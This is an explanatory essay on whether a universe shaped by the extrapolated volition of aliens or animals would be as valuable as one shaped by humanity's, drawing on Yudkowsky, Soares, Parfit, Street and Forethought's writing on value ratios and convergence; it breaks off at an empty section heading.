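# Would a universe shaped by the extrapolated volition of aliens or animals be as valuable as one shaped by humanity's?

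## What is being compared

Extrapolated volition is what an agent would want if it knew more, thought faster and were more like the agent it wished to be. Writers on the long-term future use the idea to describe what people might one day ask of a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human mind. Most of them mean humanity's volition. Fewer writers, mostly in forum essays but also in a few philosophy papers, have asked how good the outcome would be if the superintelligence followed another species' volition. The answer affects how bad human extinction would be, since aliens might later settle the stars that humans would have settled.

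In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked how good the result would be if a superintelligence carried out the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of a randomly chosen evolved alien species across the whole reachable universe, compared with what it would have done on humanity's behalf. A species' CEV is roughly the part of its members' extrapolated volitions on which they would agree. The reachable universe is the region a civilisation could in principle settle before it meets the cosmic horizon or another civilisation. In the alien case, human wishes count only as far as the aliens happen to care about them.

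The same question applies to chimpanzees, dogs or octopuses. In every version, the species gets the same matter and energy and an equally competent machine with correct instructions. Any remaining difference comes from what the species would want.

### Extrapolated volition

Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) illustrated extrapolated volition with an example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

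Extrapolating a mind is easiest when it only lacks facts. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, lists three directions in which to extrapolate: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-understanding, with some added self-control. Yudkowsky illustrates self-understanding with Fred, who decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. This is a rationalisation, because Fred's real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

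The standard that overrules Fred in this story is his own, which matters a great deal when the agent is an alien. Yudkowsky insists that extrapolation has to start from the agent as it now is, including its present notion of what would make it wiser or better. A preference for extrapolating compassion and leaving out hatred is itself a human judgement. Extrapolating another species therefore corrects its factual errors, finishes its reasoning and settles its inner conflicts by its own standards, but adds no kindness that the species would not, on reflection, want to have. Two species may end up close together if their present wants clash because one of them is mistaken about the facts, or far apart if they get along only because neither has thought its values through.

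It also follows that nobody can infer a species' CEV from its present behaviour. Yudkowsky grades extrapolations by distance. An extrapolation is at short distance if Fred, the person whose volition is being extrapolated, would agree with it as soon as someone explained it to him. It is at medium distance if he would need long education and argument first, and at long distance if he would find it incomprehensible. If Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is how to write the code of a benevolent AI, he would need years of learning, and the different people he might become in those years would probably write different code. Yudkowsky calls that unpredictability "spread" and self-contradiction within a volition "muddle".

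What to do with a universe is a question of the same kind, for humans too. Yudkowsky expects even a good human future to contain something that would horrify people today, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800. So the human side of the comparison is a future that differs from present-day human life in more than scale.

### What "coherent" adds

The word "coherent" refers to combining the volitions of a species' many members, who disagree. Yudkowsky would extrapolate people as they would develop in one another's company, since a person who made every decision alone in a padded cell would turn out differently. He would then look for wishes that many extrapolated people share and few strongly oppose. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a firm preference in 10% of humanity might balance a weak and muddled one in 60%. Where volitions diverge, the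 machine should leave the matter open. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might agree on not being turned into paperclips but never agree on pizza toppings.

Yudkowsky offered CEV as a starting procedure that humanity's extrapolated volition might replace with some other arrangement, and he ended up treating his own rules for weighing agreement as provisional. "A universe shaped by CEV" therefore means one shaped by whatever a species would set in motion if it understood the choice, which could include leaving most of the future to its descendants. Yudkowsky also accepts that humanity might turn out not to want anything coherent, in which case the attempt should fail visibly and safely. The same could happen with aliens. A species of solitary hunters might agree on little beyond being left alone, though a colony of near-identical siblings might agree on almost everything. Soares's thought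 experiment assumes that the species has a CEV to carry out. It is harder to say whether an animal has one, since its mind may hold too little to extrapolate.

### Moral standing, treatment and the value of a species' universe

People who discuss other species in this setting often confuse three questions: whether aliens and animals matter morally, whether human CEV would treat them well, and whether a universe built according to their wishes would be good. Soares's case concerns only the third.

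A being's moral standing is little guide to how valuable a universe shaped by its extrapolated volition would be. A calf's pain may count for as much as a child's, but that is no reason to expect that calves, if they became wise, would run a galaxy well. Arbital makes this distinction when explaining why CEV should not extrapolate all mammals along with humans. People may owe animals concern for their welfare and still regret acting on what extrapolated animals would want. In the entry's example, the animals now alive outnumber humanity in a vote and choose to become god-emperors over other animals, which suffer under them. Conversely, beings with no capacity for experience might, on reflection, want a universe full of happy creatures of other kinds. That universe would be good even if nothing could be good or bad for the beings who wanted it.

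*Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* infers the value of an alien civilisation's future from the moral standing of aliens. The essay considers what discovering alien life nearby would mean for longtermism, the view that the far future deserves great moral weight. It starts from the premise, credited to the philosopher Peter Singer, that alien life is morally valuable, and concludes that humanity's future is unimportant to the total value because another civilisation would take our place if humans died out. That conclusion also requires the replacement to produce about as much value as humanity would have. Someone can grant every alien full moral standing and still expect its civilisation to create very little value with the resources of space.

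How human CEV would treat other creatures is a question about the universe humanity would shape. Yudkowsky deliberately left it open, proposing to extrapolate the humans alive today and let the result determine whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. He suggested that wiser people may come to see keeping chimpanzees in cages as a crime. Arbital's fairly optimistic argument is that few people would gain much from hurting animals after superintelligence arrives, so a small group that strongly objects should be able to prevent it. But Yudkowsky also called it a real possibility that a selfish majority would vote to let anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent minds.

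The worse human CEV would treat other minds, the less valuable the resulting universe would be, and the more easily a universe shaped by alien CEV could match it.

### The value ratio

Let V be the value of a universe by whatever standard the judge holds, with an empty universe at 0. The value ratio is

R = E[V(non-human CEV)] / V(human CEV)

E stands for expected value, the probability-weighted average over everything the judge is unsure of. In the alien case, this includes which species the draw picks. In the animal case, the judge knows the species but is unsure what its extrapolated members would want. The formula treats the value of the human universe as a fixed positive number. Nobody knows what human CEV contains, so a judge who wants to allow for that uses an expected value in the denominator too. If the human universe were worth nothing or less, the ratio would be useless.

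When R is between 0 and 1, it can also be read as a probability. Suppose the judge can choose either the non-human universe for certain or a gamble that yields human CEV with probability p and an empty universe otherwise. The gamble is worth p × V(human CEV), so the judge is indifferent when p = R. If R = 0.1, a 10% chance of the human universe is as good as getting the non-human one for certain.

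R is a mean, which can be far from the typical value. Suppose ten alien species are equally likely and the human universe is worth 1. One species would produce a universe worth 0.9, and the other nine would each produce one worth 0.01. The median is 0.01, but the mean is (0.9 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.099, and more than nine tenths of that comes from a single species. Two people who agree about every species can therefore give answers that differ about tenfold, if one describes the typical alien universe and the other gives the expected value.

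If one of the nine poor universes instead contains so much suffering that it is worth −2, the median stays at 0.01, but the mean falls to (0.9 + 8 × 0.01 − 2) / 10 = −0.102, so an empty universe would be better than the draw. Rare species at either extreme can determine the sign and size of the ratio R, so an argument about what most aliens are like is not enough by itself to establish R.

"Comparable" needs the same care, because it covers claims of very different strength:

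- R is near 1. It then hardly matters, as far as value goes, which species inherits the universe.
- R is a tenth or more. Replacing humanity could still cost most of the value, but what remained would be a substantial share of it.
- R is merely positive. The non-human universe beats an empty one, which would be true even at one part in a million.

A person can consistently hold that an alien universe would be far better than nothing and that R is small.

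### The main positions

Soares guesses that a universe shaped by a random alien CEV would be far less valuable than one shaped by human CEV, but probably still much better than an empty one. Yudkowsky takes a similar view. Arbital's entry on his CEV proposal warns that many thinking species elsewhere in the universe might have extrapolated volitions as foreign to us as that of an ichneumonid wasp, whose larvae feed on living hosts.

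In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that another evolved civilisation might be a successor worth having, in part because of what such civilisations could do for one another. This suggests that R is a substantial fraction. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes Christiano and extends the discussion to AI. It argues that many people think futures under AI systems with non-human goals would be nearly worthless largely because they picture a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. That is some reason to distrust a stock image of strange minds, but it is weak evidence about R, since an AI system need not share the evolutionary past that aliens and humans have in common.

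Some moral realists, who hold that moral truths do not depend on what any agent values, expect rough parity between these universes, as do some longtermists who do not treat humanity as special. In *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, Riché (2025) states this view as the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis, that humanity's space-faring civilisation would have about the same expected "utility efficiency" as any other. In a forum comment, Riché bases this on the principle of mediocrity, arguing that humanity is one draw from all the civilisations that could spread through space, so without evidence that it differs from the rest, people should expect similar value from each.

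Riché's claim is about how civilisations would actually turn out, including the chance that each loses control of its own machines. R is defined for the case where every species gets what it would want on reflection. If most civilisations fail in the same way, their prospects could be equal even though their CEVs differ enormously in value. Equal prospects therefore would not show that R is near 1.

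The appeal to mediocrity also depends on who is judging. A comment on *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI*, an essay in the same series, gives two ways to justify the symmetry. Under moral realism, the aim is to find the best values, whoever holds them. Under anti-realism, which denies that moral truths hold independently of what anyone values, an impartial judge who values something only because humans value it should likewise value things because aliens value them. For a judge who does not extend this treatment to aliens and whose standard comes from human reflection, humanity is not a random draw in at least one respect, because it supplied the standard.

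## Whose standard decides which universe is better

To calculate R, a judge has to value two universes by one standard, and philosophers disagree about where that standard could come from. It might come from human values, it might hold regardless of what anyone values, or it might be the extent to which creatures get what they want. Two judges who agree on every fact about an alien species can therefore give very different estimates of R.

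### Good as what humans would endorse

Suppose "good" means what humans would endorse after full reflection. Human CEV then scores highest, because it produces the universe that reflective humans would choose from all those the available matter and energy allow. R therefore cannot exceed 1, and it measures how much of what reflective humans care about would exist in an alien universe. The aliens' motives make no difference. If humans value music for its own sake, galaxies full of music raise R whether the aliens love music or only use it to find mates.

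Part of the shortfall may reflect people's personal wishes rather than how well the aliens live. Most people want good lives for themselves and their families, so a universe without humans would disappoint them however happy its inhabitants were. A judge interested in cosmopolitan value, which covers all sorts of minds and ways of life, would leave out those wishes and probably arrive at a higher R.

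This standard has a problem if human reflection goes badly. If people who had fully reflected still wanted to permit the torture of innocent minds, which Yudkowsky feared, the resulting universe would by definition be the best possible one. Anyone who condemned it would be using a different standard, perhaps their own.

A standard can belong to one person, so that "good" means what that person would endorse on reflection. Human CEV is then not guaranteed to rank highest, because it combines that person's wishes with those of about eight billion other people. How far it falls short depends on how much those people would differ from that person after reflection.

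### Moral truths that any mind could find

Moral realists often compare ethics with mathematics. Alien mathematicians would presumably discover that there are infinitely many primes, and if cruelty is wrong in the same mind-independent way, alien philosophers could discover that too. Realists have no obvious reason to think that humans would discover moral truths more often than other intelligent species, so some put R near 1.

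Let h be the probability that human CEV would find and follow the moral truth, and let a be the average probability for a randomly chosen alien species. If a universe run on the moral truth is worth 1 and any other is worth 0, then R, the expected value of an alien-shaped universe relative to a human-shaped one, is a/h. A moral realist can therefore think that both are likely to fail and still expect their universes to be equally valuable. If a and h are both 20%, for example, R is 1, although each universe has an expected value of only 0.2. R is 0.5 if aliens succeed half as often as humans, and above 1 if humans are worse at finding and following the moral truth than the average alien species.

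A species that could discover the moral truth might not seek it or act on it. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that the true moral view, if there is one, would probably strike most people as very weird. Internalists hold that believing something to be wrong always brings some motivation to avoid it. If so, people might prefer not to learn truths that would demand large sacrifices, much as they now dislike lectures about giving to charity. Externalists hold that a person can accept a moral truth and remain unmoved. If so, aliens might know what a good universe contains and still build something else, since CEV follows what a species would want. Humans might do the same, so these doubts lower both a and h and have no clear effect on R.

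Even a realist may be unable to give R an exact value. Derek Parfit (2017), one of the best-known defenders of objective moral truths, claimed that truths about relative value are often indeterminate or imprecise. The human universe might be better than an alien one without being better by any particular factor.

### Value as creatures getting what they want

On a preference view, a universe is good to the extent that its inhabitants' desires are satisfied, so aliens who get what they want are doing as well as humans who do. R depends on how many inhabitants each universe supports, how strong their desires are and how fully those desires are satisfied. If the aliens' desires are as strong and as fully satisfied as humans' but each alien needs a third as much energy, R is 3. If each alien wants a star system to itself, R could be far below 1.

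*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses which values AI systems should act on. It mentions the preferences of all moral patients (all beings whose interests count morally) as an alternative to human preferences alone.

The obvious difficulty with this view is that some desires are very easy to satisfy. If a species filled its galaxies with simple minds that wanted only to count to ten, the result would rank above almost any human future. Forethought's essay raises a related worry about digital minds, which people could design to enjoy servitude and never complain. Such an arrangement might be bad even though the minds were completely satisfied. The view also needs a way to compare the strength of human and alien desires, and there may be no common unit.

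A narrower version of the preference view counts only the desires of those alive when someone makes the choice. If the judge chooses on Earth before the aliens exist, this version favours whatever present humans want, and R may be small. The preference view therefore supports parity only if "whoever exists" includes the beings that each choice would bring into existence.

| What makes a universe good | Implied R | Weakest point |
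|---|---|---|
| What humans would endorse on reflection | At most 1, set by the overlap between human and alien values | Humans could not be wrong about anything they endorsed on full reflection |
| What one person would endorse on reflection | Uncertain, because other humans may also be far from that person's values | Each judge may get a different answer |
| Moral truths that any reflective mind can find | Near 1 if aliens and humans are equally likely to find and follow them | It is unclear how minds find such truths, or why they would act on them |
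| The satisfaction of whoever exists | Below, near or above 1, depending on how many inhabitants each universe supports, how strong their desires are and how fully they satisfy them | Filling space with easily pleased beings beats almost everything else |

### Is it parochial to favour human CEV?

Favouring human CEV can look like nationalism applied to a species. People who have learned to care about foreigners, and perhaps about animals, would be putting humanity's plans for billions of galaxies ahead of those of beings who may be just as intelligent and as attached to their own way of life.

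Soares replies that he judges by cosmopolitan values, and that cosmopolitanism is itself a human value. Many people want alien minds to get what they want, even if those wants would seem bizarre to humans. This concern for others exists in human brains, and another species might not have it. A human can sincerely reject favouritism towards humans, just as a citizen can reject favouritism towards their own country.

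He also denies that a cosmopolitan must be indifferent between value systems or average them. In one of his examples, a civilisation of ant-people is about to wipe out the Fuzzies, a small species that has not yet developed advanced technology. A cosmopolitan cares about the ant-people's welfare too and would rather bargain with them than fight, but she would not care less about the Fuzzies as a compromise with them. If she had to defer equally to every value system, she would have no grounds for objecting to the massacre.

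This is a good answer to the charge of caring only about humans, but some people do hold a view closer to the one the critics have in mind. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a "humanity forever" view, on which great futures may have to be recognisably human in their values, and a future run by AI successors might seem empty even if it involved a lot of moral reflection and nothing that humans found offensive. The discussion contrasts this with the view that great futures must differ radically from humanity today. Soares is closer to the second view, since he hopes for descendants whose values would baffle him and expects meeting aliens to make the future better.

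Still, his reply depends on human reflection leading to cosmopolitanism, which he strongly suspects but cannot know. If it led to narrower values, human CEV would differ from cosmopolitan value. Someone who still judged by cosmopolitan value could then no longer say that human CEV is best by definition, and a more generous alien species might produce a better universe. So the argument justifies judging by a value that humans hold, but it doesn't establish that human CEV would serve that value best.

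An alien philosopher could make the same case for alien values. Suppose each species values its own universe at 1 and the other's at 0.05. Both are right about what their own standards imply. But since every species comes first by its own standard, the fact that human CEV ranks first by the human standard is no evidence that humans are special.

That symmetry does not make the two universes equally good, because calling them equal requires a standard that ranks them equally. Averaging the two species' verdicts is one such standard, and it gives each universe a score of (1 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.525. But this parity comes entirely from the decision to average, which a judge would have to justify. The judge would also have to explain why the average leaves out a paperclip maximiser, which ranks a universe of paperclips first.

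Averaging the species' standards would not always make their universes equally valuable, either. Imagine humans and two alien species, each of which values its own universe at 1. Suppose humans care enough about others that both alien species value the human universe at 0.2, while each alien universe is worth only 0.01 to humans and to the other aliens. The human universe averages (1 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.47, and each alien universe averages (1 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.34. Each alien universe is then worth about 0.73 times as much as the human one (R ≈ 0.73). Nobody knows whether humans are more generous than most alien species would be. If they are, a judge who gave all species' standards equal weight could still favour human CEV.

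If moral realism is true, the symmetry between humans and aliens who each prefer the universe shaped by their own values may break down completely, because one side could be wrong. If anti-realism is true, the symmetry can matter only to someone whose values give it weight. Humans who dislike arbitrary privilege might decide on reflection to give alien wishes some weight, as the golden rule recommends. By human standards, the alien-shaped universe would then be worth more relative to the human-shaped one.

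### Does reflection bring different minds together?

The choice of standard matters less if all reflective minds end up valuing much the same things. Parfit hoped that humans, at least, would. In *On What Matters*, he claimed that people who knew all the relevant facts, used the same moral concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free from distorting influences would have similar moral beliefs. He tried to show that the best versions of three rival traditions already agree about which principles to follow, and compared them to climbers going up the same mountain on different sides. Kantians look for principles that everyone could rationally will, contractualists for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists for principles whose general acceptance would have the best results.

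Derek Parfit believed that a failure to find convergence between the best versions of rival positions should cast doubt on whether we can reach any truths, according to Times Higher Education's review of the third volume of *On What Matters*.

Even if Parfit was right about the three traditions, comparing universes requires much more agreement than he found. Shared principles about lying and killing do not settle what to do with an empty galaxy. The three theories can also agree about which acts are wrong but disagree about why, and those explanations matter when someone has to decide what kinds of minds to create and how many. Humans developed all three theories, so any agreement among them may not extend to aliens or animals.

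Sharon Street, a philosopher who rejects moral realism, gives an evolutionary reason to doubt that other species would share human values. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) notes that humans in most cultures believe that their own survival is worth pursuing, that they owe more to their children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. Hardly anyone believes that altruists deserve punishment. Natural selection can explain this pattern, because creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants. Street then asks realists how this history relates to the independent moral truths they believe in.

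Realists might say that natural selection's influence on human values has no relation to moral truth. But then human values could match the truth only by luck, like a boat reaching Bermuda by drifting on the wind and tides, and most human moral beliefs are probably wrong. Alternatively, realists might say that natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Parfit suggested that it may have selected humans for responding to reasons as it selected cheetahs for speed and giraffes for long necks. Street thinks a simpler explanation works better. People who felt they should help those who had helped them behaved in ways that led to more offspring, whether or not the feeling was correct. A reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface is useful in the same way, and explaining either one requires no moral truths.

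Neither of the realist's answers gives much reason to expect a low R. If natural selection taught humans moral truths, it probably taught other intelligent species as well. If it did not, human values are as unconnected to those truths as other species' values are, so a and h are both tiny and there is no reason to expect h to be larger. The dilemma favours humans only for someone who accepts Street's own conclusion, that truths about value depend on the attitudes of valuers. Dale and Saad explain that different courses of evolution would then lead to different moral facts, much as different attitudes would have led to different rules of etiquette.

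Not every realist accepts the choice Street offers. T. M. Scanlon defends moral truths without claiming that human attitudes evolved to track them. *Reason monolithism* (2023) concludes that he avoids Street's version of the dilemma but faces another.

Most realists would add that people can correct for evolution's influence on their values by reflecting on them. Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal. But she argues that people always test some value judgements against others, together with the facts, so their reflection can never be wholly independent of the values they started with. If humans had evolved more like lions, she suggests, males might often have felt that they had to kill other males' offspring, and mothers might not have held it against them. If humans had evolved more like social insects, they might have felt that their own survival was good only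 if it was useful to the community. Street expects that in either case their considered judgements would also have been different, in loosely corresponding ways.

Charles Darwin had imagined something similar in *The Descent of Man* (1871). If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. He added that such creatures would still have some feeling of right and wrong, though their conscience would approve of the killing.

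Darwin was describing what these people would feel before any extrapolation. If they cared about the killings only as a way of feeding the hive, they might stop once they had a galaxy's worth of food, but if they valued the killings for their own sake, more knowledge would give them no reason to stop. We would face the same uncertainty about any alien custom that looks horrible from outside until we knew why the aliens valued it.

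Street and Parfit disagree most sharply about minds that have finished reflecting and still want something appalling. Parfit described a man who cares about his pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he does not care at all about those that will fall on future Tuesdays. He would choose an agonising operation on a Tuesday over a much milder one on a Wednesday, even though he knows exactly how much the Tuesday operation will hurt. Parfit thought him irrational because the day of the week is no reason to care less about agony. If Parfit is right, aliens with equally arbitrary values would be making a mistake that ideal reflection ought to correct.

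Street defended the man in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", imaginary beings with bizarre values, no false beliefs and no inner conflict. One is a version of the emperor Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer. Street accepts that such a being would have reason to do what it wants. She suggests that people resist this partly because they picture a human being, in whom a taste for torture would clash with many other desires. A Caligula without those clashes would have a mind quite unlike any human's.

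It is harder than it looks to describe an eccentric who is coherent. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) considers one of Street's readings of the Tuesday case, in which the man's preferences change at midnight. He wakes facing an agonising operation that he now regrets booking, so his earlier and later selves have conflicting preferences. A species with minds like that might have no single volition to extrapolate. If the man instead stayed indifferent during the operation, it would be less clear that he was suffering in any way that mattered to him.

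Street's eccentrics make it plausible that a mind could reflect perfectly and still want terrible things. How often evolution produces such minds also matters for R, and a philosophical example cannot show that.

More limited evolutionary arguments might even make different species' CEVs more alike. Dale and Saad describe Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer's argument that evolution undermines egoistic values but not universal benevolence, and another argument that it undermines the human tendency to favour humans. If both arguments are correct and every species would accept them on reflection, each would stop favouring itself but keep its concern for everyone, so their CEVs might converge. But this requires aliens who have some general benevolence, or can reason their way to it from nothing, and who want values free from evolutionary bias. A species that didn't mind being biased towards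 itself could understand both arguments and still favour itself.

### Two humans as a benchmark

Humans are a useful test of whether reflection leads to similar values, because they share almost all of their evolutionary history. If two humans would reach very different values after reflection, their common origin is a weaker reason to expect a human future to be better than an alien one.

People with very different worldviews agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good, but Forethought's essay gives reasons to treat this as weak evidence of deeper agreement. Such goods help people achieve almost any goal, so agreement about them can hide disagreement about the goals. Agreement can also come from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after strong pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. The most important reason is that people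 have done very little moral reflection, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two people who set out from the same place in different directions are still close together after ten metres but could be very far apart after 100 miles.

Disagreements about what is valuable that hardly matter now could become important once people can shape minds and worlds as they please. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter would both cure diseases. But with unlimited technology, the first might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss in which people had hardly any preferences, and the second might see little value in that.

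Even people who accept the same moral theory could disagree about which universe is better. Classical utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. Two of them would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what sizes and types of brain produce them most efficiently. The essay calls such open questions "free parameters". If no moral facts settle them, there is little reason to expect people who start from different intuitions to arrive at the same answers. They may also disagree about how to reflect, such as how much weight to give intuitions compared with simple principles, or how far they are willing to move from their present values.

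The walking comparison can also show when an alien would end up further from a human than another human would. If two walkers start a distance d apart and each goes a distance L in a random direction, the typical (root mean square) distance between them at the end is √(d² + 2L²). Suppose two humans start at the same spot and an alien starts 10 miles away. After everyone has walked 10 metres, the two humans are typically about 14 metres apart, and the alien is still about 10 miles from both, more than a thousand times as far. After everyone has walked 100 miles, the two humans are about 141 miles apart and the alien is about 142 miles from each of them, so its different starting point makes almost no difference. If the alien had started 1,000 miles away, it would be about 1,010 miles from each human, roughly seven times as far as they are from each other.

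An alien's initial values matter a great deal if they differ from ours by much more than reflection would change human values. Nobody has measured either amount. The calculation also assumes that each individual's values change independently, whereas Yudkowsky's CEV has humans develop together, which could keep their values similar. If moral truths guided reflection, everyone's values might converge, including those of aliens.

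MacAskill and Moorhouse set out three possibilities in Forethought's essay:

- Almost nobody converges, even among humans.
- Humans mostly converge with one another, but not with aliens or AIs.
- A reasonably high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs converge on the same moral view.

The essay argues that convergence among humans alone is less plausible than the alternatives, though many people assume it and it is the easiest way to get a very small R. If a near-best future is a very narrow target, the preferences humans share are too vague to bring them all to it. Something other than those preferences would have to lead them there, such as much better arguments for the true view, or a quality in good experiences that makes whoever has them believe they are good. Whatever led humans there would probably lead aliens there too.

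This seriously challenges anyone confident that R is tiny, but its force depends heavily on how narrow the range of good futures is. If many different futures would be nearly as good as the best one, humans might not need to agree precisely. Their values could be similar enough for each person to be happy with the futures others would choose, while most alien values still fell outside the acceptable range. The direct comparison between humans and aliens also depends heavily on how much value small differences destroy.

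If almost nobody converges, R is hard to predict, and it can be small even for a judge who thinks aliens are no worse than other humans. Such a judge might value a universe run entirely on her own reflective values at 1, and one run by anyone else, human or alien, at 0.001. If people who share her values control 1% of the human universe, it is worth 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 to her, or about 0.011. The alien universe is worth 0.001, so R is about 0.09. The human universe is worth more to her because people who share her values control part of it. If their share were one part in a billion, R would be very close to 1.

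With this much disagreement, "human CEV" might not refer to a single outcome. If people agreed on very little, Yudkowsky's procedure would leave almost everything undecided, and most of the value of the human universe would depend on how people divided it up, who was willing to trade with whom, and perhaps who had talked to whom while reflecting. The denominator of R would then be an average over many possible human futures, some of which might differ from one another as much as from an alien one.

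### Averaging R when unsure about value

Few people are certain about metaethics, so a careful judge will want to combine the answers. Suppose she gives 55% credence to the view that good is what humans would endorse on reflection, and estimates R at 0.05 if that view is true. She gives 35% to moral realism, with an R of 1, and 10% to the preference view, with an R of 2. The simplest approach is to average R weighted by credence, which gives 0.55 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.10 × 2, or about 0.58.

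That treats human CEV as equally valuable on all three views, so it isn't neutral. The judge could just as reasonably give the best possible universe a value of 1 on each view. By the human standard, human CEV would then be worth 1 and alien CEV 0.05. If moral realism is true, humans and aliens may both be likely to miss the moral truth, so she might value each universe at 0.1. On the preference view, she might value the human universe at 0.3 and the alien one at 0.6. Her three values of R stay the same, but the human universe now has an expected value of 0.615 and the alien universe 0.1225, so R is about 0.20 overall. If she instead gave alien CEV a value of 1 on every view, the overall R would be about 0.09.

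In general, the combined ratio is

R = Σ pᵢhᵢRᵢ / Σ pᵢhᵢ

where pᵢ is the judge's credence in view i, hᵢ is the value of the human universe on that view, and Rᵢ is the ratio on that view. The result is an average of the Rᵢ, with more weight on views where the human universe is worth more. To calculate it, the judge has to put the hᵢ on a common scale, and none of the views tells her how many units of preference satisfaction equal one unit of objective moral value.

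She might also think that more is at stake if some views are true than if others are. MacAskill says in Forethought's essay that he would be much more likely to have strong preferences about the whole cosmos if humans, aliens and AIs broadly converge, and that he cares less about what happens if almost nobody does. Someone with a similar attitude might multiply all the values under moral realism by 10. In the example where the best possible universe was worth 1, this raises R from 0.20 to about 0.47. With a large enough multiplier, R would depend almost entirely on the values under moral realism and would approach 1.

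Moral views that put no upper limit on value cause the same problem without anyone choosing a multiplier. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) treats these views separately from those with a limit. On an unlimited view, a universe with a billion times as many happy lives can be a billion times as good, while on a limited view the extra lives may add very little. If the judge scales the two views to agree on the value of one good life today, the unlimited view will dominate her estimate for billions of galaxies, even if she thinks it unlikely. It won't dominate if she scales them to agree on the value of the best possible universe instead.

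Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach to such disagreements. In a moral parliament, each view has imaginary delegates in proportion to its credence, and they bargain or vote over what to do, so the judge does not necessarily need a common unit of value. She could have the delegates choose between the certainty of the alien universe and a gamble that gives human CEV with probability p and an empty universe otherwise. If they voted, the delegates for the human standard, with their 55% majority, would take the gamble whenever p was above 0.05. The parliament would therefore act as though R were 0.05, about a twelfth of the figure she got by averaging the ratios. Other voting rules, or bargaining between the delegates, could give a different result.

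## The argument that small differences in values lose most of the value

Suppose a judge uses a standard that reflects human values, and an alien species shares only some of those values. R then depends on how quickly value falls as the aliens' wishes depart from the standard. Yudkowsky thinks a single omission can bring that value almost to zero. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claims that the future will be nearly worthless unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards people use to revise their morals. He was worried mainly about AI, but if the claim is also true of aliens, R is close to 0 for almost every species.

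### Yudkowsky's premises

Yudkowsky leaves most of the supporting detail to his earlier essays. The argument needs four premises:

1. Human values have many parts, such as pleasure, novelty, knowledge, friendship and contact with the real world.
2. Some parts are essential. If one of these is missing, a future that has all the others is still worth almost nothing.
3. A powerful agent creates what it values and has no reason to create anything else.
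4. An agent whose goals do not come from human values will almost certainly lack at least one essential part.

Yudkowsky supports the second premise with three imaginary minds. One has nearly all human values but no sense of boredom, so it finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time, across all the space it can reach. Another wants the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend but does not care whether either really happens, so it lives inside its own illusions. The third makes real discoveries but does not value conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this third mind is possible. He also says only some missing values would be so destructive.

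Endless repetition is pointless only to a mind that dislikes repetition. A mind without that dislike has made no mistake that more intelligence would reveal. The third premise matters because people tend to expect a superintelligence to conclude that endless repetition is pointless.

Yudkowsky uses the trade-off between exploring new options and exploiting the best one found so far to argue that a successful mind need not have human-like boredom, even if boredom is useful. An efficient agent explores only while it expects the search to be worthwhile. If it searches for a million years and has a trillion years left, it can spend 99.9999% of its future repeating the best option it found. Humans want some novelty for its own sake, even when the old favourite is better. Even if the space of possible experiences were so large that searching was always worthwhile, a civilisation could leave the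 search to a few of its members and have everyone else repeat the best result to date.

### Which premises apply to aliens

The first premise is about humans and the second is about the judge's standard, so neither changes when the agent is an alien. The third applies equally to a superintelligence that follows an alien CEV. The fourth is far less certain for aliens. A paperclip maximiser lacks every essential part of human value, but an evolved species would have rich values of its own, which might include the essential parts of ours.

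Yudkowsky seems to accept this. He names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities in *In Praise of Boredom*, and says that losing any one of them would lose most of the future's expected value. He adds that humans might want to be friends with an alien species that had independently evolved just these qualities. Such a species would have inherited nothing from humans, so his claim about "inheritance" is too strong if he means it literally. His argument requires resemblance in the essential parts, however it came about.

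R then depends heavily on the number of essential parts. Suppose there are three, and a random species has each with probability 1/2, independently of the others. One species in eight would have all three. If those species would create universes worth half as much as the human one, and all others would create nothing of value, R is 0.5/8, or about 0.06. With ten essential parts, only one species in 1,024 would have them all, and R would be about 0.0005. Estimating how likely evolution is to produce each part requires evidence from biology, which Yudkowsky's examples don't provide.

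Aliens who valued variety would at least avoid the uniform future in his first example, because they would not fill their galaxies with copies of one moment. But variety alone is not enough, since a universe of television static would never repeat itself and nobody would want it. The aliens would need to value a kind of variety that the judge cares about, such as new friendships or new ideas.

### When a small difference becomes a large loss

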